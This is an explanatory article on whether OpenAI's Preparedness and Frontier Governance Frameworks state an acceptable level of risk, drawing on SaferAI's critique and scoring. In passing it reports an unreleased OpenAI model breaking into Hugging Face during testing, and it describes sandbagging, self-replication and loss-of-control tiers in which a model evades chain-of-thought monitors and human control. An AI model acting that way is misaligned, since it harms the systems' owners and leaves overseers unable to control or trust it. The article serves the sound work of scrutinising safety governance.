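# The objection that OpenAI's safety thresholds state no acceptable level of risk

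## Risk tolerance, capability thresholds and OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI manages the most serious risks from its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The policy sorts dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI tests new models for these abilities and commits to stronger protections once a model has them. Researchers who study risk management, especially those at the French non-profit SaferAI, object that OpenAI has never stated how much risk it will accept, did not derive the two levels from any such figure, and set them too close to catastrophe.

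### Risk, tolerance and thresholds

Engineers and insurers use "risk" to mean how bad a harm would be combined with how probable it is over some period. For example, a large enough flood could pour over the top of a dam, cause it to fail and drown a thousand people in the town below. Hydrologists can estimate how often floods of each size occur, so the dam's owner and regulator can set a limit in advance, such as at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a failure in any year.

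That limit is a risk tolerance, the greatest risk an organisation will accept. It has a severity (a thousand deaths), a probability (one in 10,000) and a period (a year). Over a century, the probability adds up to about 1%. Because the limit is explicit, the townspeople can debate whether it is reasonable, and the engineers know to build a dam that withstands every flood up to the one that comes, on average, once in 10,000 years.

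A safeguard is anything that lowers the probability or severity of harm. In this example, it could be a spillway that carries excess water past the wall, or sirens in the town. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which an activity may not go ahead as planned. The regulator might order the owner to keep the reservoir half empty whenever the engineers put the chance of failure above one in 20,000 a year. That threshold is well below the risk tolerance.

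Nobody can read a probability off a dam, though. What the keeper has is a mark painted on the wall and an instruction to open the gates when the water reaches it. A capability threshold is a mark of this sort: a described ability which, once a model has it, triggers required safeguards. The mark on the wall measures water, and a capability threshold measures ability. Somebody still has to work out what chance of disaster goes with water at the mark, and whether opening the gates brings that chance back under the limit. Most of the dispute over OpenAI's levels concerns this piece of work. (Dam engineers also have an advantage that AI developers lack, since they can consult long records of floods. OpenAI is trying to guard against some harms that have never happened.)

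### What counts as High and what counts as Critical

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The abilities OpenAI watches most closely, which it calls Tracked Categories, are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it creates a plausible, measurable and severe risk that the tools of about 2021 could not have created, and if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Abilities that do not yet meet these criteria can be listed as Research Categories, which include self-replication and deliberate underperformance on tests.

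OpenAI's general definition of High covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. Critical covers capabilities that carry a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. The table paraphrases both levels for each category. The zero-day exploits it mentions are attacks through software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. A misaligned model is one that might cause harm on its own, without a malicious user.

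| Category | Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | High-standard security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Biological and chemical | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |
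| Cybersecurity | High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | High-standard security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | The same halt |
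| AI self-improvement | High | Have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security controls |
| AI self-improvement | Critical | Automate AI research fully: a superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The same halt |

The High level mainly restricts deployment. OpenAI may keep training a model at that level under security controls, and may release it once safeguards are in place. The Critical level also restricts development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. But when OpenAI wrote these rules in April 2025, it had drawn up safeguards only for High. It promised to halt development of a model that reached Critical until it had written the standard for that level.

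OpenAI describes the harm it associates with each level. At High in biology, it expects terror attacks with known agents to become more likely and more frequent. At Critical, it describes a new agent that could kill millions. These descriptions give the severity of harm and the direction of change. Apart from baseline years, the only number in the definitions of the levels is the fivefold speed-up at the Critical level for AI self-improvement, which measures the pace of research.

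### How a model passes from testing to release

Before OpenAI deploys a covered model, it runs a suite of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers use the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after it is finished. Staff then compile the results in a Capabilities Report.

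The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming (simulated attack by specialists) or a laboratory study by outsiders. The group considers test scores but is not bound by them, and OpenAI calls its conclusion a holistic judgement based on all the available evidence.

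For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, say how well those safeguards work, and assess the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group weighs their findings against the model's level of capability, the harm in question and the baseline risk from other developers' models. It then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes stronger ones or a narrower release.

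OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, expressly including whether to accept any residual risk, and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees both leadership and the group, and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

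It is therefore clear who accepts a risk on OpenAI's behalf. When OpenAI announced this procedure, it described the group's advice as a recommendation on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", and the objectors want to know how much risk counts as "safe enough".

### The documents, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. It had four levels (Low, Medium, High, Critical) and four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Staff were to test each model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored Medium or below after safeguards were added, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below. OpenAI (2023) called its estimates of the levels "speculative" and said that research would refine them.

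Version 2 followed on 15 April 2025 and is the source of everything in the table above. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because, it said, they had played no part in operations. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had given people a useful scale for thinking about how dangerous different models were. OpenAI also dropped the second round of testing, which it now called a flawed approach, so safeguards no longer lower a model's score. The beta had required them to bring the score down to Medium before release. Under version 2 a High model stays High, and OpenAI has to argue from its safeguards that the risk is nonetheless small enough.

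Version 2 also lowered the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and raised it in biology. In cybersecurity, Critical had meant zero-day exploits across all software projects. It now means exploits in many hardened critical systems, which a model will reach sooner. In biology, the beta rated a model Critical if it let anyone create a known threat, but version 2 has no such clause at that level. OpenAI's change log contains no calculation for either change.

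On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) released the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document meant to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document's Tiers 2 and 3 for cyber and biological risk repeat the High and Critical descriptions almost word for word. It also sets a much lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework does, at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

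On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited Astra and a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and said that OpenAI needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Although the press described OpenAI as "rewriting" its rules, the company wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, and gave no date.

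In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and still linked to the April 2025 framework. Searches of the news up to 1 December 2026 found no newer version.

OpenAI has since published related material. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, it said it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes its safeguards from training to deployment. At the end of November, the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, beginning with a threshold for whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits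 on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Any of this may be included in a third version, but for now the objection has to be judged against the second.

### Three claims inside one objection

SaferAI's complaint runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is that OpenAI states no acceptable probability of severe harm, which can be checked by reading its texts. OpenAI defines the severity it has in mind, which is half of a risk tolerance. SaferAI objects that the other half is missing, namely the chance of such harm that OpenAI would accept over a year or over a model's lifetime. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, made a similar point on the day version 2 appeared. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he complained that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, so the framework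 "isn't much of a commitment".

SaferAI also holds that OpenAI did not derive High and Critical from an acceptable level of risk. The lack of a published level doesn't prove this, since OpenAI could have used an unpublished one, and publishing a level wouldn't show that the thresholds were derived from it. The Frontier Governance Framework offers some indirect evidence for SaferAI's claim. Its severity threshold, measured in money, is at least a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's, yet its descriptions of cyber and biological capability are nearly the same. If OpenAI had calculated those descriptions from a severity and a probability, one would expect them to differ, unless the tolerated probability changed to match. This evidence is far from conclusive, because a successful biological attack might easily exceed both severity thresholds.

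The remaining claim, which SaferAI also makes, is that the levels are too high, so that a model could already contribute to severe harm before it triggers the safeguards, or very soon after. Stein-Perlman wrote more loosely that he felt "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber". Whether the claim is right depends on what attackers can do with a model just short of High, and on how much time passes between a model's reaching a level and someone's using it to kill people. It doesn't depend on whether OpenAI has stated an acceptable level of risk. A cautious developer could set safe thresholds without calculating them from a risk tolerance, and one that published a tolerance and correctly derived its thresholds from it could still set them too high if the tolerance allowed too much harm.

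OpenAI could quickly answer the objection by publishing a number for the level of risk it considers acceptable. To show that the High and Critical thresholds follow from that number, it would also need a series of estimates linking capability to harm. Publishing a number, however strict, would not by itself lower a threshold that was set too high.

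## Checking OpenAI's documents for a stated acceptable risk

Anyone can check whether OpenAI has published such a number, because the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework total only about forty pages. But OpenAI uses words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently" throughout, and a hasty reader can mistake them for a limit or overlook the parts of a limit that OpenAI does supply.

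### What a stated tolerance contains

A usable risk tolerance has five parts. The dam example included severity, probability and period. The other two are scope (which activities count towards the limit) and consequence (what the organisation must do if the estimated risk exceeds the limit).

A probability means little without a time period, which people often leave out. A risk of one in 1,000 per month adds up to about 11% over ten years, while a risk of one in 1,000 over the whole ten years is about one in 10,000 per year, the dam's limit.

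Leaving out the scope causes a similar problem. Someone who owns twenty dams, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, faces about a one in 500 chance that at least one fails. An AI company can likewise set a limit for one kind of harm from one model, for all harms from one model, or for everything it has in use. If ten models each carry an independent one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, the company's overall risk is about 1% a year.

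As for the consequence, a figure without one is just a forecast. The dam's owner has to lower the reservoir.

The probability doesn't have to be a decimal. A company could give a range, or it could write that a harm must be "remote" and define remote as less likely than one in 1,000 a year. The wording must be precise enough that two readers with the same estimate would reach the same verdict. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI's staff conclude that a new model, with its safeguards on, has a one in 2,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 3,000 people. A stated tolerance would let a reader tell whether OpenAI may release that model.

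### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI does state a severity. It defines severe harm in a footnote on the first page of the Preparedness Framework, and SaferAI gives it partial credit for this definition. In the same footnote, OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work also covers lesser harms. The invented model's 3,000 deaths clearly fall within the definition. One weakness is that the definition doesn't distinguish between an attack that kills 3,000 people and a pandemic that kills three million, though most people would want a much smaller chance of the pandemic.

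OpenAI doesn't state an acceptable probability of severe harm. It does write that it evaluates "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" with safeguards taken into account, so it makes some kind of estimate. But its rule for release is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that recurs about twenty times in 21 pages, and it doesn't say how much is sufficient. It also writes of keeping residual risks "at acceptable levels" and of stopping malicious users before they achieve "an unacceptable scale of harm", without defining either. Nobody could use these phrases to decide whether to release the one in 2,000 model.

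OpenAI also describes its capability thresholds as the points at which a model would bring a "meaningful increase" in the risk of severe harm. The word "meaningful" doesn't specify the starting risk or the size of the increase. Suppose the chance of a severe biological attack is one in 10,000 a year and a model doubles it. The model has added one in 10,000. If the chance is already one in 100 and a model raises it by a tenth, the proportional increase is smaller, but the model has added one in 1,000, which is ten times as much. Whether either increase is meaningful depends on whether one looks at the ratio or at the expected number of deaths, and OpenAI hasn't said which it uses.

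The closest thing to a decision rule is in an appendix on safeguards. There, OpenAI suggests that it can show that a risk is small enough by addressing each plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of a set of claims. For malicious users, it could claim that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them in time if they do, or that the people with access won't try. For a misaligned model, it lists five possible claims, including that the model cannot carry out severely harmful tasks on its own and that overseers will detect and prevent harm.

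This amounts to a standard of coverage, which is useful because safety arguments often fail when somebody has missed a route, and a reviewer can check a list more easily than a probability. However, OpenAI's test for each route is whether the claims "sufficiently" address it, which again leaves the acceptable level of risk unstated. The claims are also absolute (malicious users "cannot" cause the harm), while the evidence OpenAI proposes for them is a matter of degree, such as how often red-teamers succeed with a given amount of resources.

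That evidence could include numbers, because OpenAI commits to choosing, for each safeguard, a measure of how well it works and an "efficacy threshold", the result that counts as good enough. It might measure how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), what share of harmful activity a monitor catches, or whether a red-teamer can open a certain number of accounts without detection. OpenAI gives no threshold for any of these and calls the list illustrative.

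Such thresholds may well exist in the company's internal Safeguards Reports. OpenAI promises to publish some information about safeguards for models above High, but it may redact or summarise that information. Even a published efficacy threshold would specify how well safeguards must work, not how much risk is acceptable. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, the remaining risk still depends on how many people are trying and how much the answers help them.

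OpenAI gives no period over which it counts the risk. It reviews the framework at least once a year and reassesses a model after a significant change in how it is deployed, but these reviews don't set such a period. The omission matters most for the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy), a kind of deployment that OpenAI mentions in passing. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but not weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the risk from releasing weights has no end date.

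OpenAI is clearer about scope, at least about what it assesses. The Safety Advisory Group judges the risk "associated with the proposed deployment", one Tracked Category at a time. A later deployment needs a new assessment only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI doesn't require anyone to add up the risks across deployments, so ten releases could each pass while the total risk rose, as with the twenty dams.

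OpenAI is most definite about the restrictions it places on High and Critical models. These are real obligations, but they apply when a model reaches a capability level, and whether they have been met is a matter of judgement. OpenAI names no estimate of risk at which it would have to stop. Its chief executive may accept "any residual risks", provided only that the people making the decision consider the risk sufficiently small.

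### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI also reserves the right to change its safeguards because of what a competitor does. It sets this out in a section on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. The situation OpenAI has in mind is that another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Such a system could make severe harm much more likely whatever OpenAI does, and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

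- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This makes some sense, because someone who can get working instructions for a weapon from an unguarded model gains little from asking OpenAI's. Strict refusals also turn away some legitimate biologists. If the refusals no longer prevent attacks, they only hinder those biologists' work.

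But the clause makes OpenAI's standard depend on what others do. Suppose an absolute limit let OpenAI's models add at most two in 10,000 to the annual chance of a severe attack, and OpenAI's safeguards held the addition to one in 10,000. A competitor then releases an unguarded model, and the chance of an attack from all sources rises to 100 in 10,000. If OpenAI now relaxes its safeguards so that its models add six in 10,000, it breaks the absolute limit regardless of what the competitor did. Under the marginal-risk clause, OpenAI would instead look at the total, which has risen from 100 to 105 in 10,000, and could well decide that 5% is not a meaningful increase.

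Small increases can also build up, because OpenAI names no fixed starting point for the overall risk and could measure each adjustment from a level that earlier ones had already raised. Ten successive increases of 5% would raise the risk by 63%. OpenAI says it will stay more protective than the other developer to "avoid a race to the bottom". That promise keeps it from becoming the laxest company but sets no fixed limit on how lax it can become, since that depends on how lax the competitor is.

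In biology, OpenAI measures a model's uplift, the extra chance of success the model gives someone, against the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a competitor's release can change the safeguards OpenAI requires for a High model, but not the model's High rating.

OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. Unlike the marginal-risk clause, this provision doesn't require OpenAI to make an announcement or to keep its safeguards ahead of the other company's. OpenAI doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together. Perhaps the group uses the baseline only as context, but under the text it could also accept weaker safeguards without invoking the marginal-risk clause.

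OpenAI could still set a numerical tolerance for marginal risk by stating the most its models may add to the annual chance of severe harm. The current clause has the word "meaningfully" instead of a figure.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to the vocabulary of risk management. OpenAI says it covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and sets the bar at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The death figure is at least forty times lower than the Preparedness Framework's "thousands". But a chemical attack that killed 30 people and gravely injured 3,000 would be severe harm under the Preparedness Framework and could fall short of both newer figures. OpenAI acknowledges the mismatch and explains that the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own practices and may define catastrophic risk differently.

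OpenAI also states that it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for three groups of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election, it says its approach is still at an early stage.

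This may be the most important statement in either document for the objection, because a company that estimates probabilities could compare them with a limit. But OpenAI gives none of the estimates, and their form is unclear. It says in the same section that it estimates risks, "where appropriate and practicable", by using risk tiers, and the tiers describe abilities. An estimate could therefore be a range of probabilities or only a finding that a model belongs in Tier 2.

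OpenAI sets out three tiers for each of these three groups. A Tier 1 model in cyber offence offers about as much help as public resources do, or gives material help with known methods of attack. A Tier 1 model in biology offers little more help than a search engine would, or gives minor uplift to experts. In both areas, Tier 2 is equivalent to High and Tier 3 to Critical.

The tiers for loss of control have no close counterpart in the Preparedness Framework's main table. A Tier 2 model performs roughly as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks. It can also reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it has evaded human control. OpenAI calls these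 tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. It publishes no tiers for harmful manipulation.

OpenAI says its cyber tiers incorporate risk estimates and its biological tiers quantify uplift, but its tables contain no figures for either. Unlike the table in the Preparedness Framework, they also have no column for what OpenAI must do at each level. The tables show what a Tier 3 model can do but not whether OpenAI would find the risk acceptable.

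OpenAI covers that decision in a separate section on accepting risk. OpenAI says that when it considers residual risk, it takes into account the scale and probability of the harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also reviews the tiers and incorporates "appropriate safety margins". Its example of a margin is treating a model as over a threshold when OpenAI can't rule that out. This protects against underrating a model's abilities, but it doesn't settle how much risk is tolerable when OpenAI has measured those abilities correctly.

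OpenAI states what follows if a model's risk is above or below an acceptable level, as it would for a real risk tolerance, but it doesn't state the level. If residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", it won't deploy the model unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". If the risk is within acceptable levels, it may deploy the model, and it documents why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that justification. The only explanation of "acceptable" here is "sufficiently minimize", and the Preparedness Framework explains "sufficiently" by referring back to "acceptable levels", so the one in 2,000 model is no easier to judge.

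OpenAI's documents don't state a period over which risk is measured. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, but that is a schedule for review. It also accepts or rejects risk one model at a time and sets no limit on the total across models.

OpenAI describes the Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that it keeps under the EU's code of practice. The full text could contain a probability that the summary leaves out. In that case, the objection would still apply to what OpenAI tells the public, but not to what it tells regulators.

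### What governments ask for

Three sets of outside rules apply to OpenAI on these questions, and none requires it to publish an acceptable probability of harm.

The oldest set, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, is voluntary. OpenAI and other AI companies signed it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they had chosen the thresholds. They also promised to develop or deploy a model only if they judged that residual risks would stay below them. In a footnote, the signatories allowed themselves to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment, provided that it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. The commitments therefore do not require a stated risk tolerance, and OpenAI's High and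 Critical thresholds can count.

OpenAI's thresholds fit awkwardly with its Seoul promise about residual risk. The beta version set a limit on that risk by requiring a Medium score after safeguards. Version 2 dropped that requirement, so a High model remains over the High threshold even with excellent safeguards. To keep the promise, OpenAI needs another limit for the risk that remains, and the only candidate in its text is "sufficiently minimize".

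The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more detailed. Signing it is optional, but developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI said in a letter to California's governor that it had signed. Signatories must define risk tiers, explain how they use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why that method ensures that risks are acceptable. They must include a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

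Tiers defined by capability alone satisfy the Code's rule on tiers, which requires signatories to define them in terms of capabilities and allows them to add risk estimates or other measures. The Code also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can comply without giving numerical probabilities, for example by rating a harm as unlikely and its impact as high.

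Tiers alone aren't enough. OpenAI must also explain why each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. Its public summary lists the factors OpenAI weighs, but doesn't show why weighing them leads to an acceptable result or give a method for combining the risks.

The summary also seems to fall short of the Code on two specific points. The Code requires a signatory's tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI has designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which corresponds to Tier 3, so Astra appears to have reached the top of the scale. The Code also requires tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI has published none for that risk. OpenAI may have addressed both points in its full framework, which signatories share with the EU's AI Office.

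California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how they apply safeguards, and how they review those safeguards before deployment. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The Act sets no acceptable probability and doesn't require developers to set one. Developers must comply with the framework they publish or face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

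Making safety commitments legally binding may give a company a reason to keep their wording loose. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to keep its safety commitments, which are now legally binding, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. An outsider can compare a specific commitment with what a company did, but it would be much harder to prove that OpenAI had failed to minimise a risk "sufficiently". The law firm O'Melveny explains that large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for disclosing perceived catastrophic risks, but an employee who uses it has no stated limit to point to.

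California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The introduction to the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of failing to follow "its own internal policies", but does not cite either framework's wording on acceptable risk.

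The table sets OpenAI's two documents against the five parts of a risk tolerance.

| Part of a tolerance | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Stated: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Stated: more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |
| Probability | Not stated: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Not stated: OpenAI estimates probabilities for three groups of risks, but doesn't define "acceptable levels" |
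| Period | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scope | Partly stated: one deployment and one category at a time, with no limit on the total | Partly stated: one model at a time, with no limit on the total |
| Consequence | Stated, but triggered by capability: no deployment at High, and no further development at Critical, until OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient | Stated, but dependent on an undefined level: no deployment while residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" |

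## How SaferAI and other groups score OpenAI on risk tolerance

SaferAI made a similar assessment in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to grade all twelve companies, including OpenAI, that had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%.

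On setting a risk tolerance, no company reached 25%. OpenAI scored 16%, again in second place, behind Meta with 22%.

The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 10% means the company barely acknowledges the subject, and 50% means it addresses the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. Firm promises score higher than statements that the company "may consider" something.

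### Why SaferAI wants the tolerance in writing

SaferAI has pressed for a numerical risk tolerance since it first rated companies. It introduced those ratings in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, grading companies out of five, and found all of them far from "strong" (above four).

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for making the tolerance explicit. The first is that a company that states no tolerance still accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, and its safeguards determine how much. Suppose a dam's owner builds a wall ten metres high without explaining the height. The townspeople can measure the wall, but they can't tell whether the owner was aiming for one failure in 10,000 years or one in 500, so they can't dispute the target. The owner's engineers have trouble too, because nobody has told them what the wall is supposed to achieve.

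Releasing a model shows that a company found the model's level of risk acceptable, but not the most risk it would accept. Even if outsiders could work out the risk from OpenAI's current models, they would know only that OpenAI's tolerance was at least that high.

The other reason is that a written tolerance makes it obvious when a company weakens its standards. SaferAI did find some weakening at OpenAI by comparing the two versions of the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 dropped the beta's safety drills and its emphasis on searching for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk, and added the marginal-risk clause. But comparing texts only shows that a promise has gone or a loophole has appeared, not how much extra risk OpenAI is now willing to accept. Some changes are also hard to classify. For example, OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and raised it in biology, which makes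 it unclear whether it became more cautious or less. If OpenAI had published a limit, it would have had to show that the new thresholds still met it, or else change the limit in public.

### How OpenAI's 16% adds up

SaferAI gives 80% of the marks for this item to the definition of a tolerance and 20% to the process behind it. Three equally weighted criteria cover the definition and two cover the process. The third column of the table shows the grade, and the fourth shows its contribution to the 16%.

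| Criterion | Share of the item | OpenAI's grade | Points | What a full grade requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance defined at least in words | 26.7% | 50% | 13.3 | An explicit maximum risk for every area of risk, which may take the form of a scenario |
| Tolerance at least partly in numbers | 26.7% | 10% | 2.7 | A probability for every area, attached to a scenario or to a numerical severity |
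| Tolerance fully in numbers | 26.7% | 0% | 0 | A numerical severity and a numerical probability for every area |
| Outside input | 10% | 0% | 0 | A structured way for the public to contribute, and conditions under which regulators must |
| Comparison with other industries | 10% | 0% | 0 | A justification, such as a cost-benefit analysis, if the tolerance is looser than in nuclear power or aviation |
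| Total | 100% | | 16 | |

SaferAI gives OpenAI most of its credit for describing harms at the Critical level, such as the new biological agent that could kill millions. It treats these scenarios as risks that OpenAI implicitly considers unacceptable. It also gives partial credit for the definition of severe harm, but complains that OpenAI doesn't explicitly link its thresholds to this definition or specify how many thousands of deaths it means. SaferAI gives the 10% in the second row for the same definition, as a sign that OpenAI has at least thought about measurement.

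The 50% in the first row looks generous, because a scenario only describes what might go wrong. OpenAI never states a maximum acceptable chance, zero or otherwise, of a new agent killing millions. A stricter grader could have given 25%, lowering the total to about 9%.

As an example of a good risk tolerance statement, SaferAI's glossary gives a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A statement like this for each area of risk would meet all three definition criteria and raise OpenAI's score on the item from 16% to as much as 80%. If OpenAI instead attached probabilities to its existing scenarios without quantifying the deaths or damage, its score could reach about 53%.

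The item makes up 8.75% of the overall grade, so raising OpenAI's score on it to 80% would add 5.6 points to the company's total, taking it from 33% to about 39%, ahead of Anthropic. OpenAI could therefore reach the top of the ranking by adding a few sentences, even if it chose the numbers in them arbitrarily.

SaferAI has a separate criterion, worth 3.25% of the overall grade, for whether a company shows that its thresholds and safeguards keep risk below its tolerance. OpenAI scores 25% on this. It gets some credit for pairing reports on capabilities with reports on safeguards, but it doesn't explain in advance why the safeguards will be enough. The marginal-risk clause also counts against it, and publishing an arbitrary number for its risk tolerance wouldn't fix either problem.

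### Meta's higher score

Meta lists the "catastrophic outcomes" that it must strive to prevent in each area of risk it covers, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. SaferAI gave this list 75% on the first criterion and gave OpenAI 50%, which is one step lower on the grading scale. The two companies have the same grades on the other four criteria.

Meta hasn't stated an acceptable probability either. SaferAI gave it 10% on the second criterion because Meta hoped its publication would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits, but notes that Meta doesn't connect this hope to a risk tolerance.

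The two documents still differ in how clearly they connect harms to thresholds. Meta writes that it starts from the outcomes, maps how they could come about, and then defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the resulting scenarios. A reader can follow the reasoning from harm to threshold, at least in outline. OpenAI lists a capability alongside its associated harm, which makes the reasoning harder to reconstruct. However, Meta's test could miss a model that makes an attack much easier without "uniquely" enabling it.

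Elon Musk's company xAI came third on this item with 13%. It gives a figure for misuse, namely more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but no tolerance for loss of control. Anthropic, the leader overall, scored only 7%, because SaferAI could find a tolerance only by inferring one from its capability levels. (SaferAI graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.)

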